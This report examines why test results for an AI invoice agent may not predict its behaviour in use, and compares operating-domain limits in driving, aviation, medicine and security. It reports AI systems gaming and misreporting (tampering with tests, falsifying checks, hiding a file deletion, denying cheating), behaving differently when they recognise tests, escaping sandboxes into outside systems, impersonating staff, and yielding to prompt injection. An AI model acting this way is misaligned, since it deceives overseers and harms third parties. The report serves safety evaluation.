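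Two re-analyses from the autumn examined how well human time measures difficulty. In an October paper, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AIs on the 228 older tasks to fit a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The curve predicted held-out results better than the line. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

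For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincided, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They warn, however, that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than those in the suite. Month-long tasks could be much harder for an AI than day-long ones, or hardly harder. A certifier cannot find out which by extending a curve fitted to shorter tasks.

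*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) examined the effect of errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. They rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR's trend is therefore better established than its figure for any one model, but a certificate has to concern one particular agent. The certifier of an invoice agent can avoid errors in human times, because it can check whether the ledger is correct without knowing how long a clerk would have taken to produce it.

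## Why can an agent that passed its tests behave differently in use?

The calculations above treated the prepared months as a fair sample of the invoice agent's real work. Suppose instead that a share *a* of real months contain something that no test month contained. If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of the months that resemble the tests and a fraction *q* of the others, its failure rate in use is

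(1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*.

The 299 clean test months support a claim that *p* is below 1%. If one real month in twenty contains something new, and the agent fails in half of those, its failure rate in use could be about 3.5%. Even an agent that never failed in a month like the tested ones would fail in 2.5% of real months. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit on *p* but give no information about *a* or *q*.

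The measured value of *p* can also be wrong. An agent may behave better because it is in a test, or get full marks for work it did badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. People who evaluate AI often call the difference between test results and behaviour in use the evaluation gap.

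### Clean tasks and missing conditions

Testers tend to prefer tidy tasks, with the files in place and a right answer that a program can check. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that many benchmarks contain tasks that people never do, and that the test setup is part of what is measured. For example, an agent can fail unfairly if the marking program expects a file in a location that the instructions never mentioned. But tidy tasks probably overstate an agent's ability more often than they understate it, since METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

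Agents can also work less honestly when tasks are harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that checks the result. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. If every test invoice has a matching purchase order, the invoice agent can easily do the check. In a real office, the order may be missing and the supplier may not answer, and the agent might then record a check it never made.

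Real suppliers also include fraudsters. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a three-week prompt injection competition and reported the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios with 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.

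At the 0.5% rate, an agent has about a 63% chance of yielding to at least one of 200 independent attacks. Most accounts departments will not face 200 attempts by people competing for $40,000 in prizes, but a fraudster who finds a message that works can send it to many companies. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that in another Gray Swan competition, between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models. Zou thinks fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks do not adapt to the agent. A certification test that sends the same 5,000 hostile emails to every agent has this problem despite its size.

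### What builds up during a run

Suppose a supplier changes its bank details for a legitimate reason, and the invoice agent saves a note that this supplier's changes need no further checks. Later that month, the agent accepts a forged email that changes the details again. A fresh copy of the agent, without the note, might have rejected that email.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that retains information is, for testing purposes, a different system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. The paper adds that testers cannot use the variation in a model's single answers to predict how a long run will vary, because each output becomes part of the next input.

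A mistake may also stay hidden for a long time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how an agent can misunderstand an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until it gets stuck in a loop. Agents often take more than 40 steps when fixing software problems, and models reason less well as they have more material to keep track of.

These are mostly arguments about how agents work, and direct measurements are harder to find. Thaman's benchmark substitutes chains of tasks for longer runs. Chains can show how one step affects another, but they do not reproduce the memory an agent builds up over several weeks in the same office.

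### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and it threatens a test's validity if the model then behaves differently. Suppose the invoice agent recognises nine out of ten prepared months as tests and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks one in 5% of the months it takes to be real. It would break a rule in only 0.5% of the test months, which gives the same 22% chance of a clean 299-month test as before. An agent that broke a rule in 5% of all months, whether or not it recognised them as tests, would have about a one in 4.6 million chance of a clean test.

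The difference between tests and use is likely to be greatest for behaviour that involves a choice, such as whether to exceed a payment limit. An agent that cannot read a faded invoice in the office will probably fail to read one in a test too. So a certifier may have good evidence that the agent is competent but much weaker evidence that it will follow the rules.

*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, the agents often tampered with the tests to pass, sometimes even though the instructions forbade it. The study also compares how often Claude Opus 4 tampered with the tests when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test and when it wrote that it was real use. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the situations that prompt a model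 to mention a test may differ in other ways, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation awareness as one of several tendencies that undermine human control, and describes them as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". It calls for evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being evaluated. A certifier cannot currently assume that a test would still work in that case just because the agent never mentioned being tested.

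### Agents that exploit the scoring

A test program might check whether the invoice agent's ledger agrees with the bank statement. An agent that has lost track of a payment could add a false entry to make the totals match. It would pass the test, and in use it would produce a ledger that balances but is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work the check was meant to measure.

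Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A test that only measured free space would have marked this as a success.

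Cheating rates vary too much between models for a certifier to assume a typical rate for "AI agents". Knowing the developer is not enough either, since Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Even a low rate in 25 scenarios does not establish a low rate elsewhere. If repeats of a scenario added no information, a certifier who saw no cheating in any of the 25 could claim only that the agent cheats in fewer than 11% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. An agent could also score well because it recognised the scenarios as tests.

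Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so a certifier cannot rely on asking an agent how it got its result.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a tool to search its old test records for cheating. One kind that NIST describes is solution contamination, in which an agent uses information it would not have in the real setting. For example, an invoice agent might use an answer key it found in a shared folder. CAISI staff checked every case they reported, but they acknowledge that the tool may have missed others.

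Reading an agent's reasoning can help detect cheating, but not always. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit justification in the written reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that agents sometimes mention in their reasoning that they were told not to cheat, then cheat anyway.

Testers can remove many of the opportunities to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts. The agents completed as many tasks as before. But a certificate based on such a test may overstate how honest the agent will be in use, for example if the laboratory locks the folder with the answer key but the accounts department leaves its approval records open to editing.

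### Agents that work with other agents

The supplier might sell the invoice agent as a team, in which one agent reads emails, another updates the ledger and a third makes payments. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to test whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent that uses the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would already cost an average of $1,080 across all 100. The agents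 therefore had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, and each wrote a part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each combination about 30 times.

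The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A certifier therefore could not predict a team's behaviour from the single agent's results, or from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points, a reduction of 84%, once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. This is a statistical association, not proof of cause, and a Claude model labelled the behaviours. This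 explanation fitted the news task less well.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program. So a certificate for a team of invoice agents would need to specify how the team divides responsibility, as well as which model it uses. The size of the effect in invoice work is unknown, because the study forced a conflict between safety and cost and did not cover other companies' models.

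Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

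In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A laboratory that tests one isolated copy of the invoice agent could easily see a rate near 2%, while an office that connects the agent to other companies' agents might see one closer to 44%.

Vaid's results also provide some of the missing evidence about what an agent carries over from earlier work. Agents worked on a new problem with no record of other agents' submissions. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An agent's earlier experience can therefore affect whether it cheats on a task that looks clean to the tester.

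### From the model to the deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels, and evidence from one level does not automatically apply to the next.

| Level | In the invoice example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model | Interpretation, reasoning and choice of actions |
| Agent | The model with its memory, ledger access and bank connection | Information it selects itself, lasting notes and real payments |
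| Deployed system | The agent with other agents, the accountant and the company's procedures | Delegation, shared responsibility and people's reliance on the agent |

A test of the model might show that it recognises 99% of forged bank details when asked to examine an email. The agent has to decide for itself whether to examine the email, and may check the details against an outdated supplier register. In the deployed system, the result also depends on the accountant who approves the changes. If the agent misses 1% of forgeries and the accountant catches 90% of those, one forgery in a thousand gets past both. But if the accountant starts approving changes after a glance because the agent has been right for months, and catches only half of what it misses, one in two hundred gets through. A test of the model or the agent alone would give the same result as before, because neither has changed.

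Richard and colleagues found the same kind of problem throughout established practice. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions about the system being tested, including that its behaviour is repeatable and that its connections to other systems are fixed. They argue that agents weaken all eight. The test results may still be accurate, but they become weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in use. The paper concerns military command and control, where mistakes are more serious than a misdirected payment, but the assumptions are just as relevant to an accounts department.

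They cite two disclosures from July 2026 as signs that even testing the model is an open problem. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the models were trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation, and that agents had begun to communicate with one another in ways nobody expected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to difficult tasks without a safe exit, which recalls Thaman's results on harder tasks.

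Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

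The most worrying part for a certifier is that the people running the tests were wrong about the test conditions, in one case for months. A report can therefore misdescribe the circumstances even if it accurately records what an agent did. The certifier would have to check the test environment directly, for example by confirming that the invoice agent's "simulated" bank cannot send money.

These incidents do not show how often the companies' released products would do the same, because both companies had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI states that its production protections would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Evidence about the model alone can therefore make a deployed system look more dangerous or safer than it is, so the certifier needs evidence about the system with its safeguards in place.

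### Better simulation and tests in real conditions

One response is to improve the tests. Testers could copy a real accounts department in detail, including its contradictory emails and half-corrected ledger, and then try the agent in real offices before certifying it. Each step would help with some causes of the different behavior more than others.

| Cause | What better simulation does | What a trial in real offices does |
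|---|---|---|
| Tasks cleaner than real ones | Removes most of it, if testers copy real records with their errors | Removes it for the offices in the trial |
| Missing users, tools and data | Covers only those the testers know about | Covers those that appear during the trial; new kinds of fraud remain |
| State that builds up | Removes it for simulated runs as long as the real ones | Removes it up to the length of the trial |
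| Recognition of tests | Removes some clues, but testers cannot be sure the agent was fooled | Removes much of it, unless the trial looks different from normal use |
| Exploiting the scoring | Closes the loopholes that testers find in the test | Reveals it only if someone checks the actual outcome |
| Other agents | Covers the combinations that testers include | Covers the agents present in those offices |

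The simulation would be hard to build. Huo and colleagues point out that testing a whole agent requires an environment close to the deployed one, realistic users, and a way to check every file, database entry and outside service the agent may have changed. There is also no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough. In open-source agent projects, only 7 to 8% of tests concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. Even if the invoice agent's certifier devoted a much larger share of its tests to these requirements, it would still have no accepted way to tell how much of a real office the simulation had covered.

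A trial in real offices also has the sample-size problem. If 20 offices each use the agent for three months without a failure, the certifier has 60 agent-months of evidence. If those months were independent, the certifier could claim a monthly failure rate below 4.9%. But months in the same office share suppliers, staff and software, so the real limit is somewhere between 4.9% and the 14% that 20 independent months would support.

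Testing an agent in real conditions also exposes outsiders to its mistakes, even though they have not agreed to take part. A supplier's invoice might go unpaid during a trial, for example. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in an outside company's evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. They did not access any private data. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

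The certifier can reduce the danger by letting the agent propose payments while a clerk makes the real ones. But the clerk will then correct the agent's mistakes before they affect later work, so the trial will not test the long chain of consequences it was supposed to test. If the certifier instead lets the agent pay up to 50 euros per invoice, the chain remains, but the agent does not face the larger invoices that attract fraud. A staged trial could raise the limit gradually, but the first months without a clerk and with the full 5,000-euro limit would still be new to the agent, and the company would be taking the risk.

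Test recognition and undetected cheating are the hardest causes to eliminate. An agent in a trial may notice extra logging or an unusually attentive accountant. If it falsifies a check but the money still goes to the right supplier, people may have no reason to investigate. An independent audit of a random sample of payments would catch some of these cases, and an agent cannot easily prepare for it without knowing which payments the auditor will choose. The audit would give the certifier better evidence about the offices in the trial, but the agent could still behave differently in an office with different software, fraudsters or other agents.

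## How do driving, aviation, medicine and computer security limit a certified claim?

A certifier with good evidence about twenty offices could certify the invoice agent only for similar offices. The certificate would state the operating conditions under which the claim should hold: the users, tasks, tools, permissions, environment and oversight. Makers of vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and security software already work with such limits.

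Writing the conditions down does not by itself make the agent safer. In the earlier calculation, *a* was the share of real months that contain something no test month contained, and *p* and *q* were the agent's failure rates in familiar and unfamiliar months. Suppose a monitor notices a share *d* of the unfamiliar months in time and stops the agent, and stopping does no harm. The failure rate in use is then

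(1 − *a*)*p* + *a*(1 − *d*)*q*.

With the earlier figures (5% for *a*, 1% for *p* and 50% for *q*), a monitor that detects nine out of ten unfamiliar months would cut the failure rate from about 3.5% to 1.2%. A limit that appears only in the manual leaves *d* at zero, so it helps only if people obey it.

### Automated driving

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. *VeriODD* (2025) traces the concept to SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation, and to related standards. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD's scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A shuttle's ODD might be the marked roads of one business park, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h, without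 snow or thick fog.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including shuttles in a fixed area and lorries that drive between two depots. The manufacturer defines the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The vehicle must monitor those conditions, such as rain, fog, light, lane markings and type of road, detect when one is no longer met, and anticipate leaving the ODD.

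At the boundary, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest possible place and warning its operator, if it has one. It should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a lorry travelling at 80 km/h stops in under six seconds, after about 62 metres. The vehicle may set off again only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

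The operating manual, with its restrictions, is an annex to the approval certificate. If the manual excludes snow, the certificate supports no claim about how well the shuttle drives in snow. It does support the claim that the shuttle will stop when snow begins, and that claim needs its own evidence.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through this argument for automated lorries and describes ODD exits as inevitable on open roads. The lorry has to measure the conditions correctly, determine that it has left its ODD, and carry out the manoeuvre. If each step worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, about 3% of exits would go wrong.

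Stopping can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. *Automated vehicles* (2026) observes that the main safety standards cover a drive only until the vehicle stops.

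### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, with largely the same technical content. One is a Global Technical Regulation, a non-binding template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt into their own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

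Both texts require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and neither relies on a fixed set of pass marks. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft template, the manufacturer must state the ODD's geographical limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that ODD. The authority can use three kinds of evidence to check the argument.

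| Evidence | What the authority does with it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Judges whether the test environments are credible, and may ask for demonstrations or more tests | Situations that nobody thought to include |
| Audit of the maker's safety management system | Examines how the maker finds hazards and manages safety from development to use | Bad driving by a vehicle from a well-run company |
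| In-service monitoring and reporting | Receives the maker's reports of significant safety events | Any danger that has not yet caused an event |

The audit also covers the maker's analysis of scenarios, so the authority can ask why the tests include heavy rain but no flooded underpass. If a car later meets a flooded underpass, the maker has to investigate, report the event if it is significant, and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

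Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This seems sensible, given how many miles of test driving a fleet would need by Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But approval then depends on how well an authority can judge a long argument by the manufacturer.

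Some automated driving systems ask a person in the vehicle to take over before they resort to stopping. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* reports that under the UN rules such a system must check that the person is ready and bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds. China's mandatory standard, published in July 2026, has a similar requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicle designs, while the states grant permission to test and operate driverless vehicles, as *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes. The manufacturer sets the conditions a vehicle is designed to handle, and a state can permit it to operate in only some of them.

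### A limit that drivers could ignore

In May 2016, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on struck a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Tesla intended the system for roads without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, known as the operational design domain (ODD). In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in Florida in a very similar crash. Tesla maintained that ODD limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

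Tesla was right that the law treats driver assistance and automated driving differently. Under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, only an automated system may let the driver disengage from driving, because only it can manage everything reasonably expected within its ODD. But in both crashes, the limit depended on a person who had come to trust the system. The accountant who supervises the invoice agent could come to trust it in the same way after several months without an error.

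### Aviation

A crew can also leave the certified conditions without knowing it. In October 1994, an ATR 72 airliner was circling over Indiana in icing conditions, waiting to land at Chicago. Regulators had approved the type for flight in icing under a standard that assumed droplets were typically no more than about 0.05 millimetres across. The NTSB found that the freezing drizzle that day contained much larger drops, which the crew had no instrument to measure. Ice built up behind the inflatable strips that clear it from the wings, the crew lost control, and all 68 people on board died. The US Federal Aviation Administration added larger drops to its standard in 2014.

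The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing requirements for machine learning. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". A company applying for approval must describe that domain and show that its training and test data represent it. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a new issue of its guidance in June 2026.

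EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a complete AI-based system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the operational domain might list airports, approach paths and weather, while the component's ODD might list image brightness, distance to the runway and camera angle. A dirty lens could take the component outside its ODD even when the system is within its operational domain, on a clear day at an approved airport. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers on defining either one.

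*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains why these descriptions are often incomplete. Experts can usually give a range for each condition, but specifying how the conditions interact is much harder. For example, a suitable landing speed depends on the weather and the visibility.

They propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition *i* gets a function *α*ᵢ(*x*), between 0 and 1, that measures how close a new condition *x* is to it. The overall score is

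*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*)),

and *x* counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. An approach that scores 0.6 against one recorded flight, 0.5 against another and zero against the rest gets 0.8. If the data include conditions known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the functions near them until those conditions score low enough.

A system could calculate this score in flight and warn the crew when it falls too low. But the score covers only the quantities someone chose to record. If the records had included temperature and cloud cover but not drop size, the ATR's crew might have received no warning.

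An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the pilots usually take over when the system leaves its declared domain. The approval gives them no reason to rely on the system there. EASA cautions that a human in the loop is not enough without training, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover. EASA also asks how the operator will detect degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

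EASA suggests that software tools aviation companies use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. By the same reasoning, a certificate for an invoice agent would need to establish less if a clerk checked every payment, but the agent would then save the company much less work.

### Medicine

US device law limits the claim to a device's intended use, which is the purpose intended by the people responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer this purpose from labels, advertising and other evidence. The manufacturer proposes the use and, if the device needs authorisation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the device for that use, with indications that specify the disease and the patients.

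In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with the eye disease, and specified the camera. According to the FDA's announcement, clinics should not use the software for pregnant patients or for people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it gave the correct result for 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others. A clinic cannot assume those rates for a pregnant patient, because the disease can progress very quickly during pregnancy.

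The software can detect when some of these conditions are not met. If a photograph is too poor, the software gives no result and prompts the staff to take another. But it cannot detect from a photograph of the retina that the patient had an injection last year, so the staff have to ask.

Doctors in the United States may generally use a legally sold device for a purpose outside its indications, although the manufacturer may not promote that use. The FDA's authorisation then provides no evidence that the device works for the patient, and the doctor's judgement has to make up for it. An accounts department that raises the invoice agent's payment limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros makes a similar decision, probably with less understanding of the risks. (The FDA can also authorise certain planned software changes in advance, but those concern the device and not how doctors use it.)

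A regulator could also grant a much narrower permission. In an invented example, a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after the AI issues them, and then checks a weekly sample.

Ordinary software can easily enforce the list by rejecting any drug not on it. Deciding whether a patient has acne or some other skin disease is harder, and the doctors' reviews would have to catch wrong diagnoses. If they found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors was below 3%. After 500 cases without one, the limit would be 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctors miss nothing and that later patients resemble the first ones.

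The weekly sample is a weaker check. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a doctor reads 50 of them, and an update introduces a fault that affects 1% of prescriptions. The doctor has about a 40% chance of seeing a faulty prescription in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks, but by then about 40 patients would have received one. The short list limits the damage in the meantime, because the wrong acne cream is usually far less dangerous than the wrong heart medicine. Good results with acne treatments would give the state little reason to let the same AI prescribe heart medicines.

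### Computer security

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The vendor writes a security target, which identifies the product and version, the threats it should resist, its security functions, and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as that the administrators are trustworthy. The vendor can base the security target on a protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product, often written by a government or a group of buyers.

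An independent laboratory then examines the product in its evaluated configuration, meaning the specified version, components and settings. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The laboratory tests the security functions but takes the assumptions as given, so it does not check whether any customer's administrators are trustworthy.

Customers have to keep the product within the evaluated configuration, usually by following a setup guide that the laboratory has checked. An administrator or a program can compare the settings with the guide. But unlike a shuttle that stops in the snow, a firewall normally keeps running after someone changes a setting. The certificate then no longer covers the firewall, and the people who rely on it may never find out.

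Microsoft's Windows 2000 is a well-known example of a certificate that means little if buyers overlook its assumptions. In October 2002, it received a certificate at the fourth of seven assurance levels. Its security target followed a US protection profile written for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the profile was not intended for determined attackers, so the certificate was little evidence that a computer connected to the internet was secure. A higher assurance level means a more thorough evaluation against the same list of threats.

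In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Blaster did not strictly contradict the certificate, because the attack came from outside the user community assumed in the evaluation. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but customers who installed it for protection no longer had the exact configuration that the laboratory had evaluated.

### What an office agent may lack

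*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) to AI systems in general. In the four older fields, limits work best where people can measure the conditions, stop safely, keep the design stable and learn from past failures. An invoice agent may lack some or all of these advantages.

Measurable conditions are the easiest to provide in part. The banking software can check an amount, a currency or an account number, just as a car can measure light and rain. But no instrument can measure whether a supplier's email is honest or a dispute is routine, and the agent's worst mistakes may well depend on that. The ATR's crew and the buyers of Windows 2000 were in a similar position, because they could not read the condition that mattered most off an instrument or a settings page.

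A safe stopping state is harder to find for an agent on a long task. A parked shuttle is usually safer than one that drives on through snow, and retinal screening software can refuse to give a result. The invoice agent can stop before a payment at the cost of a late fee. But stopping halfway through correcting the ledger leaves the accountant with partly wrong records, and it doesn't recover money already sent. An aircraft can't stop safely in the air either, but it has trained pilots who have followed the flight, while an accountant who takes over from the agent in the third week may know nothing about the first two.

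The older fields also mostly certify a stable design. An approved aircraft or firewall stays much the same until someone changes it. The EU's driving rules require the vehicle to record which software version was running at each safety-related event. An invoice agent's code may also be fixed, but its saved notes change as it works, and the model's provider may replace the model.

Accident investigators could identify the gap in the icing standard, and regulators could then close it for later aircraft. Reports of injuries from medical devices and public lists of software flaws serve a similar purpose. Office agents have no comparable public record, and a company that discovers a misdirected payment generally has no duty to report it publicly. Whoever writes the operating conditions for an invoice agent therefore has to guess which conditions matter.

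## Can operating conditions be defined and enforced for a general-purpose agent?

Researchers have proposed several formats for writing those conditions. Khlaaf wrote an early one for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can assess the risks of all of them together. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf therefore proposes that an assessor of an AI system examine each intended use separately and describe it under five headings.

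The application domain is the field of work, such as finance or health. Users and agents include everyone the system affects or depends on, from the people whose data it processes to the person who supervises it. Khlaaf lists nine roles for that supervisor, such as correcting errors, carrying responsibility or slowing the process down. The vector is the part of the system through which harm can enter or spread, such as its training data or user interface. Protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability, help identify people the system may treat unfairly. Assets are what the organisation could lose, including money and data.

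The assessor combines the headings to find hazards, then grades each hazard by severity and likelihood. For the invoice agent, one combination would be a forged email that a busy accountant misses and that empties the company's account. The headings can help an assessor think of hazards, but they do not set a boundary. A shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) includes a top speed, whereas "finance" and "money" do not specify which payments the agent may make. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to later research.

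### An operational envelope for one agent

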